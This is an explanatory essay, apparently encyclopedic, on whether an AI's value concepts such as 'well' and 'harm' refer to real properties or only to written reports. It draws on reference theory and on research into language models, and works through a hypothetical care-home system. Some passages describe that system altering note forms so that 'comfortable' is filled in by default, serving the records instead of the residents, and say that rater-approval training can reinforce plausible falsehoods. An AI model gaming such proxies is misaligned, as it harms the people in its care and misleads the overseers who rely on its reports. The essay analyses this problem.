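# Whether an AI system's value concepts pick out properties of the world or only roles in text

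## What does it mean for a concept to pick out a property of the world rather than a role in text?

Large language models are AI systems trained on very large collections of text. They learn from this text to use value concepts, such as harm, wellbeing and fairness, which people use to judge how good or bad things are. It is an open question what these concepts are about in a model. They might be about harm and wellbeing themselves, about the way people describe things, or about nothing at all. The question belongs partly to the philosophy of language, where theories of reference try to explain what connects a word to the thing it stands for, and partly to AI alignment, which studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people want from them.

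Suppose an AI system runs a care home. It schedules staff, orders medication and adjusts care plans, and its job is to keep the residents well. It has no cameras or sensors and learns about the residents only from written records: carers' notes, medication charts, complaints and letters from relatives. One evening a carer writes "comfortable" beside a resident's name, although the resident is in pain. Perhaps the resident did not want to bother anyone, or the carer was in a hurry. The system classifies the resident as being well and leaves her care plan unchanged.

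Whether the system has made a mistake depends on what its concept of "well" is about, though its behaviour that evening is the same either way. If the concept is about how residents fare, the system has got her condition wrong, as a doctor who trusted the same chart might. If it is about what the records contain, the system has made no mistake, because the record does read "comfortable".

### Reference and internal role

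Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing or property it is about. The extension of a general term such as "rabbit" is the set of things the term is true of. A concept's internal role, or conceptual role, is the pattern of inferences and associations it has inside a mind or a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example that someone who grasps the word "brother" will infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and then infer "x has parents". In the care-home system, the role of "well" might include steps from "refuses food" to "perhaps not well" and from "well" to "no change of medication".

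Some philosophers hold that an expression's meaning is its role, and the view has attractions. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, points out that students of mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by using them to solve problems, not from separate definitions. Value words look similar, since it is hard to explain "harm" to someone who doesn't understand "victim", "injury" or "blame".

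The best-known difficulty for the view comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like water. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, an Englishman living then, could have had an exact double on Twin Earth, with the same thoughts and habits of speech. Yet Oscar's word "water" would have referred to H2O, and his double's to XYZ. The two words would have had the same internal role but different references, so internal role alone does not fix reference.

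Tyler Burge's examples suggest that the argument applies to more than substances, which matters here because wellbeing is not a substance. In the most famous example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002), a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. The belief is false because arthritis is a disease of the joints. If his community had used "arthritis" for rheumatic complaints in general, the same man, unchanged internally, would have had a different belief, and it might have been true. Burge made the same point about sofas and contracts.

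Two-factor theory is a response to cases like these. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes meaning as having two components: an internal role, which lies entirely in the head, and an external factor, which consists in the relations between what is in the head and the things it refers to. Hartry Field, Brian Loar and Colin McGinn had each proposed a version. Loar's, as Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, describes it, paired a "psychological" content that depends only on the individual with a "social" content that depends on natural and social surroundings. Field's was the most exact. For Field, two sentences A and B have the same internal role if and only if

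P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C,

where P(A | C) is the degree of belief a person gives to A on the supposition that C. Oscar and his double would agree on every one of these probabilities, and what they were talking about would still differ.

The external factor also lets two-factor theory avoid an objection that Jerry Fodor made to theories based on role alone. Suppose the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were a procedure for finding a certain sentence in a certain library book. Fodor argued that the question would then be about that sentence, not Napoleon. Block accepts that this would defeat a theory in which role determines what language is about. In two-factor theory, the external factor determines this instead, so the question is still about Napoleon. The care-home system is uncomfortably close to Fodor's example, because it can find out who is well only by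 looking up entries in records.

Gilbert Harman preferred to do without a second factor. He let a concept's role include things outside the body, so perceiving red things is part of the role of the concept red. Block calls these "long-arm" roles and doubts that Harman's view differs in substance from his own, since the part of the role outside the body serves as a theory of reference. The choice between the two views changes little in the care home case. On Harman's view, the question is whether a concept's role extends only to the notes or through them to the residents.

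A harder problem is how the two factors fit together. Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked why a sentence could not have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replied in the 1998 entry that the theory does not restrict which roles go with which truth conditions, and that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces the question. If that is right, even a complete list of the inferences the care-home system draws with "well" would not establish what "well" refers to.

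The 1986 paper gives internal role more importance, and the two positions are in slight tension. There Block argues that role determines how a term gets its reference, though not what the reference is. His example, taken from Saul Kripke, is the name "Moses". Told that the man behind the stories was a fig merchant who did none of the things in the Bible, people conclude that Moses did not do those things, rather than that Moses never existed. Their response reflects how the name works in their thinking, and it shows that the name does not stand for whoever fits the description. A similar test applies to "well". If the system is given a record that reads "comfortable" and still treats it as possible that the resident is unwell, its concept functions as a concept of something beyond the record. This is some evidence that the concept picks out a property of the world, but it is weaker in a language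 model than in a person, because people often write that records can be wrong, and a model could learn to repeat the remark.

### What training on text supplies

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a plain account of how developers build these systems. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token,

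P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. After this has been repeated over trillions of words, the model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers next train it on examples of good answers, then on human rankings of its responses, so that it favours the kind of answer people prefer. Many also use automatic rewards, for instance when a program the model has written passes its tests.

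During pretraining, the model never encounters the things the text describes, which is the main reason for saying that the external factor is missing. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the point with an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages until it can use their words correctly. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) recounts their argument that skill with the word "coconut" would not help the octopus if it suddenly had to find a coconut. Ratings do not obviously supply the missing factor. A person who ranks two answers about a resident's care usually sees the answers and not the resident, so the ratings, too, are about text.

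Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn much of a concept's internal role from text, because human concepts produced the text. They compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's path, which is possible because gravity produced the path. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, relevant only for some words. "Justice" means something to people, they note, although nobody can point to its referent.

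The probabilities a language model learns resemble the ones in Field's definition, but the resemblance is partly misleading. Field's probabilities measure how strongly a person believes a sentence is true, while a language model's measure how likely a piece of text is to come next. If carers in a home habitually write "comfortable" about people in pain, a model that predicts their notes well will give "comfortable" a high probability even when it is unlikely to be true.

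Training a model to predict text does not mean that its concepts must be about text. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to go from "developers trained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens". This confuses the objective that shaped a system with a description of what the system does. Researchers have to examine a trained model to find out how it works inside. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) counts five established positions on whether a model's words can refer at all.

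### Three readings of "well"

On the world reading, the system's concept of "well" refers to wellbeing. The records are evidence about wellbeing, and the system is wrong when it judges that the resident in pain is well. If this reading is right, the system will revise that judgement when other evidence suggests she is not well, such as a request for stronger painkillers on her medication chart or a letter from her daughter that mentions her wincing. It will do so even if no carer will ever change the entry.

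On the report reading, the concept refers to a feature of descriptions or judgements, in this case being recorded as "comfortable". The judgement about the resident is then true, and the daughter's letter matters only if it makes a different entry more likely. This reading has several versions, because the feature could equally be what a typical carer would write or what an inspector would approve. These can differ from one another and from the resident's condition.

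On the no-reference reading, the concept has an internal role but refers to nothing, so the judgement is neither true nor false. The system moves from one piece of text to the next along learned associations. Whether it follows the letter or the entry depends only on which associations are stronger, not on any fact about what the concept refers to. The reading is hard to test by behaviour alone, because the system's outputs could match those expected on either rival reading. Support for the no-reference reading comes mostly from theories of what reference requires. For example, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only where the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them.

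The disagreement between the world and report readings is an instance of an old problem about error. Block describes a person who sometimes applies "dog" to coyotes. A list of the occasions on which the person uses the word does not show which uses are mistakes, even though we would like to say that the person means dog and is sometimes wrong. Similarly, a log of every resident the system has classed as "well", including some who were in pain, fits both a concept of wellbeing applied with errors and a concept of good records applied perfectly.

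The idea of a latent variable, a quantity in a model of the world that is inferred and never directly observed, makes the contrast more precise. Gravity is latent for someone who has only the moon's positions, and wellbeing is latent for the care-home system. Suppose that 20 of every 100 residents are in pain on a given evening, and that carers write "comfortable" for 95 per cent of those who are comfortable and for half of those in pain. Then 76 comfortable residents and 10 in pain have the entry "comfortable", so about 12 per cent of the 86 entries are false. If "well" refers to wellbeing, a system given these rates should leave a 12 per cent chance that any resident with that entry is unwell, whereas if "well" refers to the entry, all 86 are certainly well.

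The system would have to learn such rates without observing pain, from how entries, prescriptions and letters are related. It might manage this. Piantadosi and Hill cite AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein shapes. It often places the parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions. But wellbeing is only one of the hidden quantities that would help to predict care notes. The carers' writing habits are another, so training a model to predict the notes would favour learning both.

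Now suppose a new manager disciplines carers who record pain, and they begin to write "comfortable" for 95 per cent of the residents in pain, the same rate as for residents who are well. This is a distribution shift, a change between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is later used on. The number of "comfortable" entries rises from 86 to 95, and 19 of them are false. That is one in five, the same as the share of all residents who are in pain, so the entry no longer gives any information about whether a resident is in pain. On the report reading, nine more residents are now well, but on the world reading the number of well residents has not changed.

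Shifts matter because, before they occur, the candidate concepts may apply to almost all the same cases. Putnam remarks that if every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of the same animals but differ in meaning. In a home with honest and careful carers, "well" and "recorded as well" would be nearly such a pair. No example from that home would favour one concept over the other, so a model trained there could have learned either.

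Failure after a shift is limited evidence for the report reading, because a system whose concept refers to wellbeing can also fail if it does not know about the new manager's policy. It will keep giving each resident with a good entry a 12 per cent chance of being unwell, which is a mistaken estimate but still an estimate of wellbeing. To distinguish this case from the report reading, one has to give the system the missing information, such as a memo describing the policy, and see whether its estimates change.

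### Words, representations and goals

"The system's concept" can mean several things, and which one is meant may change the answer on any of the three readings. When the system writes to a relative that her mother is well, the sentence is in English and the relative will take it to be about her mother. The words may get that reference from other people. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes Steffen Koch's proposal that text from a language model inherits reference from its training data, at least for names and some other terms, much as a person can refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation about him. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, which is also about outputs, the sentence would have no meaning of its own.

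A model's representations are patterns of activation that form as it processes text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether these representations, as well as the model's outputs, refer to the world. The answer for one may not hold for the other. For example, a woman can read a true statement about her mother in a letter even if nothing inside whatever produced the letter responds to her mother's condition.

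Researchers can study a model's representations directly, commonly with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to read what they encode. If a probe could recover from the care-home system's activations which residents were in pain, that would show that the information was present, but Millière and Buckner stress that it would not show that the system used it. To show use, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether behaviour changes. For example, when researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model, its subject–verb agreement got worse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also cautions that a match between a model's internal states and something outside it does not establish that the model represents that thing, because models sensitive to different properties of their input can have similar internal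 geometry.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) applied several of these methods to value concepts. It located directions in models' activations for moral value (virtuous against harmful actions), grammatical value (well-formed against ungrammatical sentences) and economic value (expensive against cheap objects). It also tested the models' behaviour and used ablations, which remove a direction and measure the effect. In many of the models, though not all, the directions overlapped more than they should. A direction that responds to kindness, correct grammar and high prices does not correspond neatly to any one property that people call good, even when the model writes about kindness in ordinary English.

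The goal a system's behaviour serves, meaning the outcome its actions tend to bring about across a range of circumstances, is a separate matter. Suppose the care-home system can change the form on which carers write their notes, so that "comfortable" is filled in by default. If its behaviour serves good records, this is as useful as treating pain and takes much less effort. If its behaviour serves wellbeing, the change achieves nothing and destroys evidence. An accurate representation of pain does not settle which goal the behaviour serves, since a human manager can know that residents are suffering and still work only on the paperwork. So a system could write sentences that refer to wellbeing, carry an internal representation that tracks it, and still act for the sake of the records.

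The goal matters most to the resident. A designer who wants the system's actions to serve the resident's wellbeing has to aim them at a latent variable, which the system never observes. Alignment researchers use the term "pointers problem" for the difficulty of saying what in the world such variables correspond to.

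## Can a concept learned from text refer to anything outside text?

The care-home system is connected to residents only through writing. If its concept of "well" refers to how residents fare, this indirect connection must be enough for reference. Two-factor theory requires a concept to have some link to the world as well as an internal role, but doesn't specify what that link is. Philosophers have proposed several. A word might keep the reference that earlier speakers gave it. A state inside a mind or machine might refer to whatever regularly causes it, or to whatever it has the function of tracking. These proposals can imply different answers about "well" and "harm", partly because the first concerns the sentences a model writes and the other two concern its internal states.

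### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model is more like ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", or more like Luke, a logic student who sends that sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, whereas Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke may have read nothing else about Peano and have no way of telling him from Gödel. His use of "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If a name instead referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true.

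A common argument against reference in language models is that they receive only the forms of words, and a word's form does not settle what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words in a training corpus also have histories, and that a word's history can fix what it refers to even for someone who knows nothing about that history. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and can communicate only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to converse this way and wrote about Peano, most people would say that he had referred to Peano. A critic can say that the example persuades because Izzy is a person.

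On this account, "harm" in a model's output would refer to actual harm, because the people who wrote the training text used the word mostly for burns, frauds and bereavements, and only occasionally for reports of them. False records do not change what words refer to. When a carer writes "comfortable" beside the name of a resident in pain, the entry is false because the word has kept its meaning. If the system then writes that the resident is well, its sentence is false for the same reason.

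Widespread misuse can change an expression's meaning. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of "beg the question", which once meant only to assume a premise that is up for debate. It now also means to raise the question, because so many people used it that way. If carers everywhere wrote "comfortable" whenever a resident needed no action, the word might come to mean that in care notes, and a model would acquire both meanings.

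Putnam's example of elms and beeches raises a different difficulty for value words. Someone who cannot tell the trees apart can still use "elm" to refer to elms, partly by deferring to people who can. Botanists can settle which trees are elms, but it is less clear who could settle whether an old woman is doing well. Her doctor, her daughter and she herself might all disagree, and each has some claim to decide. Mandelkern and Linzen concede that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, and that what its words refer to may therefore be indeterminate, though they think the same is true of people to a lesser degree.

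Belonging to a speech community may also require more than exposure to its words. Kripke, who did much to develop the historical account of names, thought a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think an implicit, undemanding intention of the kind a child might have would be enough, and they leave open whether a model can have one.

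Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model can use a name to refer without intending to use it as other people do. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, and separates learning a name from using it later. People use familiar names automatically, so later uses require only that the speaker not intend a new reference, a condition that a system without intentions trivially meets. When a name is learned, something must ensure that the learner's use continues other people's use. Koch thinks a model's design does this in place of the intention that people have, because pretraining makes the model continue words as its sources used them.

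The argument extends to paradigm terms, which get their reference from samples. "Water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as certain samples in the actual world. Social terms such as "money" and "point guard" may work similarly if the samples belong to a relatively objective type. Koch does not discuss "harm", but one could treat burns, frauds and bereavements as samples and let "harm" apply to whatever is of their type. The word would then refer only if the samples share a type. Critics who use Moral Twin Earth, a version of Putnam's story with moral words in place of "water", deny that moral words work this way.

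Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not think that training can replace the intention to defer to other speakers. They agree that people can borrow a name's reference while knowing little about what it names, but hold that the borrower still implicitly defers. A reader who picks up "Peano" from a web page acquires a concept that explains her later uses of the name. If she calls her aardvark Peano, a different concept explains her use of the name for the animal. In their view, nothing in a model explains its use of a name in this way, since a model computes which tokens are likely to follow others, and the same architecture can process protein sequences or brain scans.

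Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that deference often leaves meaning unsettled. A woman called Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see the cricket bat and would naturally take her to mean that. What she said still seems false, so her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant. Context-dependent words also need an intention, to select a standard. Malik, who is five and 130 cm tall, is quite tall for his age but short for a human being. Similarly, a woman of ninety with arthritis may be quite well for her age but unwell by the standards of the whole population. If the care-home system writes "She is quite well" and has no intention that selects a standard, then on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view there is no fact about what the sentence means.

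Part of this case depends on an oversimplified description of how models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the initial vector. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a transformer, the design behind current models, then recomputes each word's vector from the words around it. "Bank" can therefore end up with different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans, and so can "bat" when it refers to different kinds of bat. Whether such a difference amounts to an implicit intention depends on what intentions are.

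Green raises a separate doubt about Koch's replacement for intention, disputing that models apply words just as their sources did. People call a beach ball red because they see that it is red, and they use words to apologise and to warn. A carer who writes "comfortable" has normally looked at the resident, but the system that repeats the word has not. Green also finds the argument too narrow, because it covers names and kind terms but not quantifiers, logical words or modals such as "must". Among value words, "harm" might be a kind term, but "good", "fair" and "should" are harder to tie to samples.

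Green's own proposal applies to all the words a model uses. A person who knows no Swahili can utter "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog barks, while treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. Green, following J. L. Austin, calls this a phatic act and holds that the words keep their usual meaning in it. Models are sensitive to grammar, so on this view their words keep their usual meaning too. This is probably the least demanding way for a model's "good" and "harm" to refer. Such reference implies little about the speaker, since "mbwa" refers to dogs even when the person uttering it doesn't know this.

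Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reach a similar result by comparing models with photocopiers. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty copier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, though nobody meant to make the copy. They call this derivative reference. New sentences are harder to explain because they have no original. A program that drew single words at random from a library might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would refer, but the sentence would be an accident, like letters formed by windblown sand. Lederman and Mahowald think a language model's new sentences are meaningful because the model is causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. If it were trained on gibberish, it would produce gibberish.

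In reply, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English\*, with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If speakers of English\* had produced a corpus with the same statistics, a model would have learned the same weights from it and given the same outputs. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. The example has some force against Lederman and Mahowald's test but none against borrowed reference. A model trained on English\* would inherit the references of English\*, just as Putnam's Oscar and his double match internally while their words refer to different liquids.

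Grindrod concludes more generally that theories of mental content are the wrong test of whether a model's sentences are meaningful. Words belong to a language before any particular speaker uses them, so a sentence can be meaningful even if nothing inside the speaker or machine qualifies as a thought with that meaning. Grindrod applies Gareth Evans's account of names, on which some speakers sustain the practice of using a name through their dealings with its bearer. Other speakers only draw on the practice, and this is all that models can do. In the care home, the carers' dealings with residents keep words like "comfortable" referring to something, and the system relies on those dealings.

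A system cannot borrow the reference of a word that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the French Revolution and the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although no earlier text uses it for him. They consider whether the intentions of raters, developers, users or readers could explain the reference, and find problems with each. One solution they offer is interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Suppose the care-home system invents a label for a kind of distress that nobody has described, and groups some residents under it. The system might intend the label to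 refer to that distress if interpretationism is right. Otherwise, something other than intention or borrowing has to connect the label to the distress.

### Which link in the chain?

Causation might connect a concept learned from text to something outside it. On the simplest causal theory, an internal state refers to whatever regularly causes it. In the care home, the causes form a chain. A resident is in pain, a carer notices and writes a note, the note becomes part of a corpus, and the model processes a token from that corpus, which produces an internal state. Every link in the chain helps to cause that state. The distality problem is to explain why the state should refer to the pain and not to a nearer cause, such as the note.

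Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with a frog that snaps at flies. Light reflected from a passing fly makes a pattern on the frog's retina, which activates cells in its brain. The activity of those cells could be about the fly or about the pattern. The frog also snaps at specks of dirt. If the activity refers to whatever causes it, it refers to flies or dirt, and a frog that swallows dirt has made no mistake. The same two problems arise for a model. Its state might be about the record of pain rather than the pain itself. False records also produce the state, so it might be about either pain or false records of pain.

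Choosing the strongest correlate does not help, because this favours the nearest link. If pain affects the state only by way of the record, then

I(state; pain) ≤ I(state; record),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Each step of the chain can lose information about the event, and none can add any.

Fred Dretske's answer depends on having more than one way to detect the same thing. His example was an animal that can detect a poison by either of two signs. If both signs produce the same internal state, that state indicates the poison rather than one particular sign, since it can occur without that sign.

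The same reasoning applies to the home if the system has several kinds of record. Suppose that a carer's note, the medication chart and a relative's letter each match a resident's true condition 80 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the system's state follows the majority. All three records are right in 0.8³ = 51.2 per cent of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 per cent, so the state matches the resident's condition in 89.6 per cent. It matches any given record in only 84 per cent, because the other two outvote that record in the remaining 16, so the state correlates better with the resident's condition than with any single record.

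The state still perfectly matches one near thing, which is what most of the records indicate. Dretske replies that such a combination of signs can be what the state represents only while the list of signs is fixed. An animal that learns new signs by association has no fixed list, and what all its past and future signs have in common is the poison. Language models also seem able to add new signs fairly easily. If a model's prompt includes a memo announcing that a blue dot on a chart now marks distress, the model can immediately treat blue dots as signs of distress.

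On Dretske's answer, how far a concept's reference reaches depends on where the routes meet. If the note, the chart and the letter all repeat one carer's remark, they meet at the carer's opinion, and the answer doesn't extend the reference beyond it. For "pain", the training text contains testimony from very many people who felt pain, saw it or treated it, and it is hard to find anything short of pain that links their accounts. The reference of "harm" is less secure, because writers who share a culture also share opinions about what is harmful. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, and most people described bleeding as a treatment, so their reports met at a shared opinion as well as at the patients' condition. Tallies of deaths were a separate route. Without such routes, a model's state could track what people consider harmful at least as closely as it tracks harm.

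Fodor's test asks which causes depend on which. A horse on a dark night may make someone think "cow". The thought is still about cows, according to Fodor, because horses would not cause it if cows did not, whereas cows would go on causing it if horses stopped. In general, a state S refers to X and not to Y if

Y → S would fail if X → S failed, and X → S would survive if Y → S failed,

where the arrows stand for causal connections. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence.

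The test seems to favour the report reading when applied to the chain. If carers stopped writing about pain, pain would no longer produce the state, but a sentence reporting pain would still produce it in the trained model. If such sentences stopped producing the state, pain could not produce it either. So the influence of pain depends on the influence of reports, and not the other way round.

Fodor addressed the corresponding problem for vision, which is why a thought caused by light from a cow is about the cow rather than the light. A cow can produce endlessly many patterns of light, so the thought does not depend on any particular pattern, and Fodor did not accept an open-ended list of patterns as a meaning. The same argument rules out particular wordings as the meaning of a model's concept of pain, since endlessly many sentences can report pain. It does not obviously rule out "reported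 as being in pain", a single general property that covers all of them.

Fodor's later comparison of experts with scientific instruments is more promising. Someone reading a thermometer thinks about the temperature, not the mercury, and stops relying on the mercury if they learn that the tube is cracked. Similarly, a model might stop treating "comfortable" as a sign of comfort if it were told that carers no longer record pain honestly. The influence of reports on the model would then depend on its information about their connection with pain. This condition is weaker than Fodor's, which concerns the connection itself, but it lets researchers test the direction of dependence.

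### What training selects for

Fodor's test concerns dependence at a given time, regardless of how the connections arose. Teleosemantic theories start from that history and hold that a state refers to what some process of selection gave it the function of tracking. The frog's ancestors survived because snapping brought them flies. In Grindrod's summary, this is why a frog that shoots its tongue at dirt has misrepresented the dirt as a fly.

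Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a theory of this type to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. As Grindrod reports, they set two conditions. A model's internal states must carry information about things in the world through a causal connection, and the model's history must have given it a function that involves the world. They think text can provide the causal connection, because people today are also connected to Aristotle only through texts and testimony. The second condition is harder to meet, and whether a model meets it depends on what its training selected for.

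According to Grindrod, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting the next token is a task wholly within language and so gives a model no function directed at anything outside it. If so, the state associated with "well" would at most have the function of tracking where words like "comfortable" are likely to appear. Grindrod agrees about pretraining and reads Coelho Mollo and Millière as sympathetic to this view. The argument is that a model trained on an artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing would presumably predict that language just as impressively.

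This argument is weaker than it looks under teleosemantics, because the theory makes function depend on actual history. If a line of frogs had lived on food pellets, their states would have had a function involving pellets, but that does not show that the states of ordinary frogs are not about flies. Likewise, a model trained on meaningless strings has a different history from one trained on care notes, even if both predict well.

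The narrowness of the goal doesn't settle what a model's states refer to, either. Selection favoured frogs that left offspring, but nobody concludes that the frog's state refers to offspring. Grindrod notes that for Ruth Millikan, a leading teleosemanticist, representation depends on how a system serves its function, and in particular on a mapping between its internal states and conditions outside it. A model could serve the function of predicting notes by using a state that maps onto pain, because pain helps to explain later entries about painkillers, broken sleep and visits from the doctor.

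Training would then have kept the state because it tracked pain, and the world reading would hold for it. But training would also keep a state that tracked carers' writing habits, if this improved the predictions. Where the records differ from the actual pain, training always corrects towards the records. So pretraining can produce a state whose function is to track pain, but does not guarantee one.

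Mandelkern and Linzen report that Butlin was more hopeful about chatbots, though Grindrod adds that Butlin has since modified his position. A chatbot can have a task outside language. If developers shape a system to recognise illness from what patients write, its success depends on the illness, and its states could have the function of tracking it. On these theories, a purpose counts only if it has shaped the system's states. The care-home system would therefore qualify if its developers had shaped it to keep residents well, but not merely because a home had bought a general-purpose model and given it that job.

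Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that fine-tuning, the further training on people's ratings that follows pretraining, could give a chatbot the function of matching its answers to the world if the raters judge answers for truth. But this training favors whatever answers the raters approve. If raters can check the answers, they will tend to approve true ones, and the training can then be said to have selected those answers for being true. But a rater who reads that a resident is well, and has only the same notes as the chatbot to go on, will approve the answer if it looks right.

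The comparison with the frog fails for a model trained on raters' approval. Selection preserved the frog's habit of snapping only because some snaps caught flies, since snapping at dirt never fed a frog. But approval strengthens a model's tendency to repeat a falsehood just as it does a truth. A concept of "well" learned this way would have the function of tracking what raters approve, unless the ratings were based on outcomes, such as the findings of a medical examination.

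Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that examples in a prompt can set a standard of correctness beyond how likely the text is. A prompt might contain several residents' notes, each followed by what a doctor found on examining the resident, and then ask about one more. The correct answer is what the doctor would find. But the model's weights stay the same throughout, so it is hard to say what has undergone selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can absorb the standards of a particular domain, such as the rules of a game, from enough records of play. GPT-4 can play tic-tac-toe without being taught the rules. Games are an easy case because a complete list of moves captures nearly everything about a game of tic-tac-toe, whereas care notes leave out much of what matters to a resident's wellbeing.

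Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning could make the difference between meaning and no meaning, because it is a relatively marginal step and GPT-3 wrote impressive text without it. Lederman and Mahowald similarly object that models trained without human feedback produce apparently meaningful text. This is persuasive for sentences, which can get their meaning from the language they belong to, but less so for internal states. On a teleosemantic theory, a state's function depends on what it was selected to do, not on how impressive the system was before fine-tuning. Post-training has also become less marginal since GPT-3, as developers have added automatic rewards to human ratings.

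### Structure and profiles

If Piantadosi and Hill are right that reference is only one part of some concepts' roles, a model could have much of what matters in the concept "harm" without a link to any actual harm. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the example of an AND-gate, a simple electronic component. Its table of inputs and outputs matches the table for the word "and", but its 1 and 0 may stand for high and low voltage or for any other pair of states, and the table doesn't determine which. Value concepts raise a similar problem. Harm has victims, causes and remedies, and reported harm has reported victims, reported causes and reported remedies, so a model's pattern of inferences could fit either.

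Søgaard has defended a stronger claim about structure. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, the vectors inside a model represent meanings because their arrangement has nearly the same shape across languages, and nearly the same shape as perceptual and physical spaces. Such a match would rule out many interpretations, but it would do little to separate harm from reported harm, since the two have nearly the same structure as long as most reports are accurate.

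*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* explains reference through referential profiles rather than a single link between a word and a thing. These profiles are structured sets of descriptions, memories, inferences, social uses and practices of correction through which people converge on a topic. Writing about Paris leaves traces of such a profile in text, and training turns these traces into numerical relations that let a model distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. The paper claims only a derivative form of reference for models.

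Correction matters for value words because people often correct records of wellbeing in writing. Someone may write in a letter that a patient's chart read "comfortable" but her daughter found her in tears. A profile that included such corrections would represent charts as fallible. This fits the world reading better than the report reading, though a model may reproduce the pattern without applying it to the chart in its prompt.

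When the care-home system writes to a daughter that her mother is well, the letter is about her mother's wellbeing if people use "well" to refer to wellbeing and a model can inherit that reference from them. In that case, the letter is false if her mother is in pain. Inheritance may therefore settle what a model's words refer to, but it leaves open what the model's internal representations track. The state that led the system to write the letter might track the mother's pain, the carers' entries or the answers that raters approve, and the word "well" would have the same history in each case.

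## Are there real properties for "harm", "wellbeing" and "good" to pick out?

If a model inherits a word's reference from the people who use the word, then the word refers to something in the model's use only if it does in theirs. People who write "water" are writing about a liquid even if they don't know its chemistry. It is less obvious that people who write "good" are writing about a property, and those who think so disagree about which one. The answer may also differ between value words, because "harm" describes injury or loss as well as judging it bad for someone, while "good" often expresses only a judgement.

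### Wellbeing and the deceived resident

Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit in sorting theories of wellbeing into three families. According to hedonism, how well a person's life goes depends only on the pleasure and suffering in it. According to desire-satisfaction theories, it depends on how far she gets what she wants. According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and control over one's own life, make a life better even for someone who doesn't want or enjoy them. Most such lists also include pleasure.

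Suppose a resident of the care home has a son who has stopped phoning, and a carer with a similar voice rings her every Sunday and pretends to be him. She enjoys the calls, and when anyone asks, she says she is happy and means it. The carers correctly write "content" in her notes.

| Theory | Standing of her report that she is happy | Is she doing well? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Strong evidence of her pleasure, in which wellbeing consists | Yes, unless she finds out |
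| Desire satisfaction | Evidence of her feelings, but not of whether she has what she wants | Less well than she thinks, because she wants her son to phone |
| Objective list | Evidence of one item, her pleasure | Less well than she thinks, because her contact with her son is not real |

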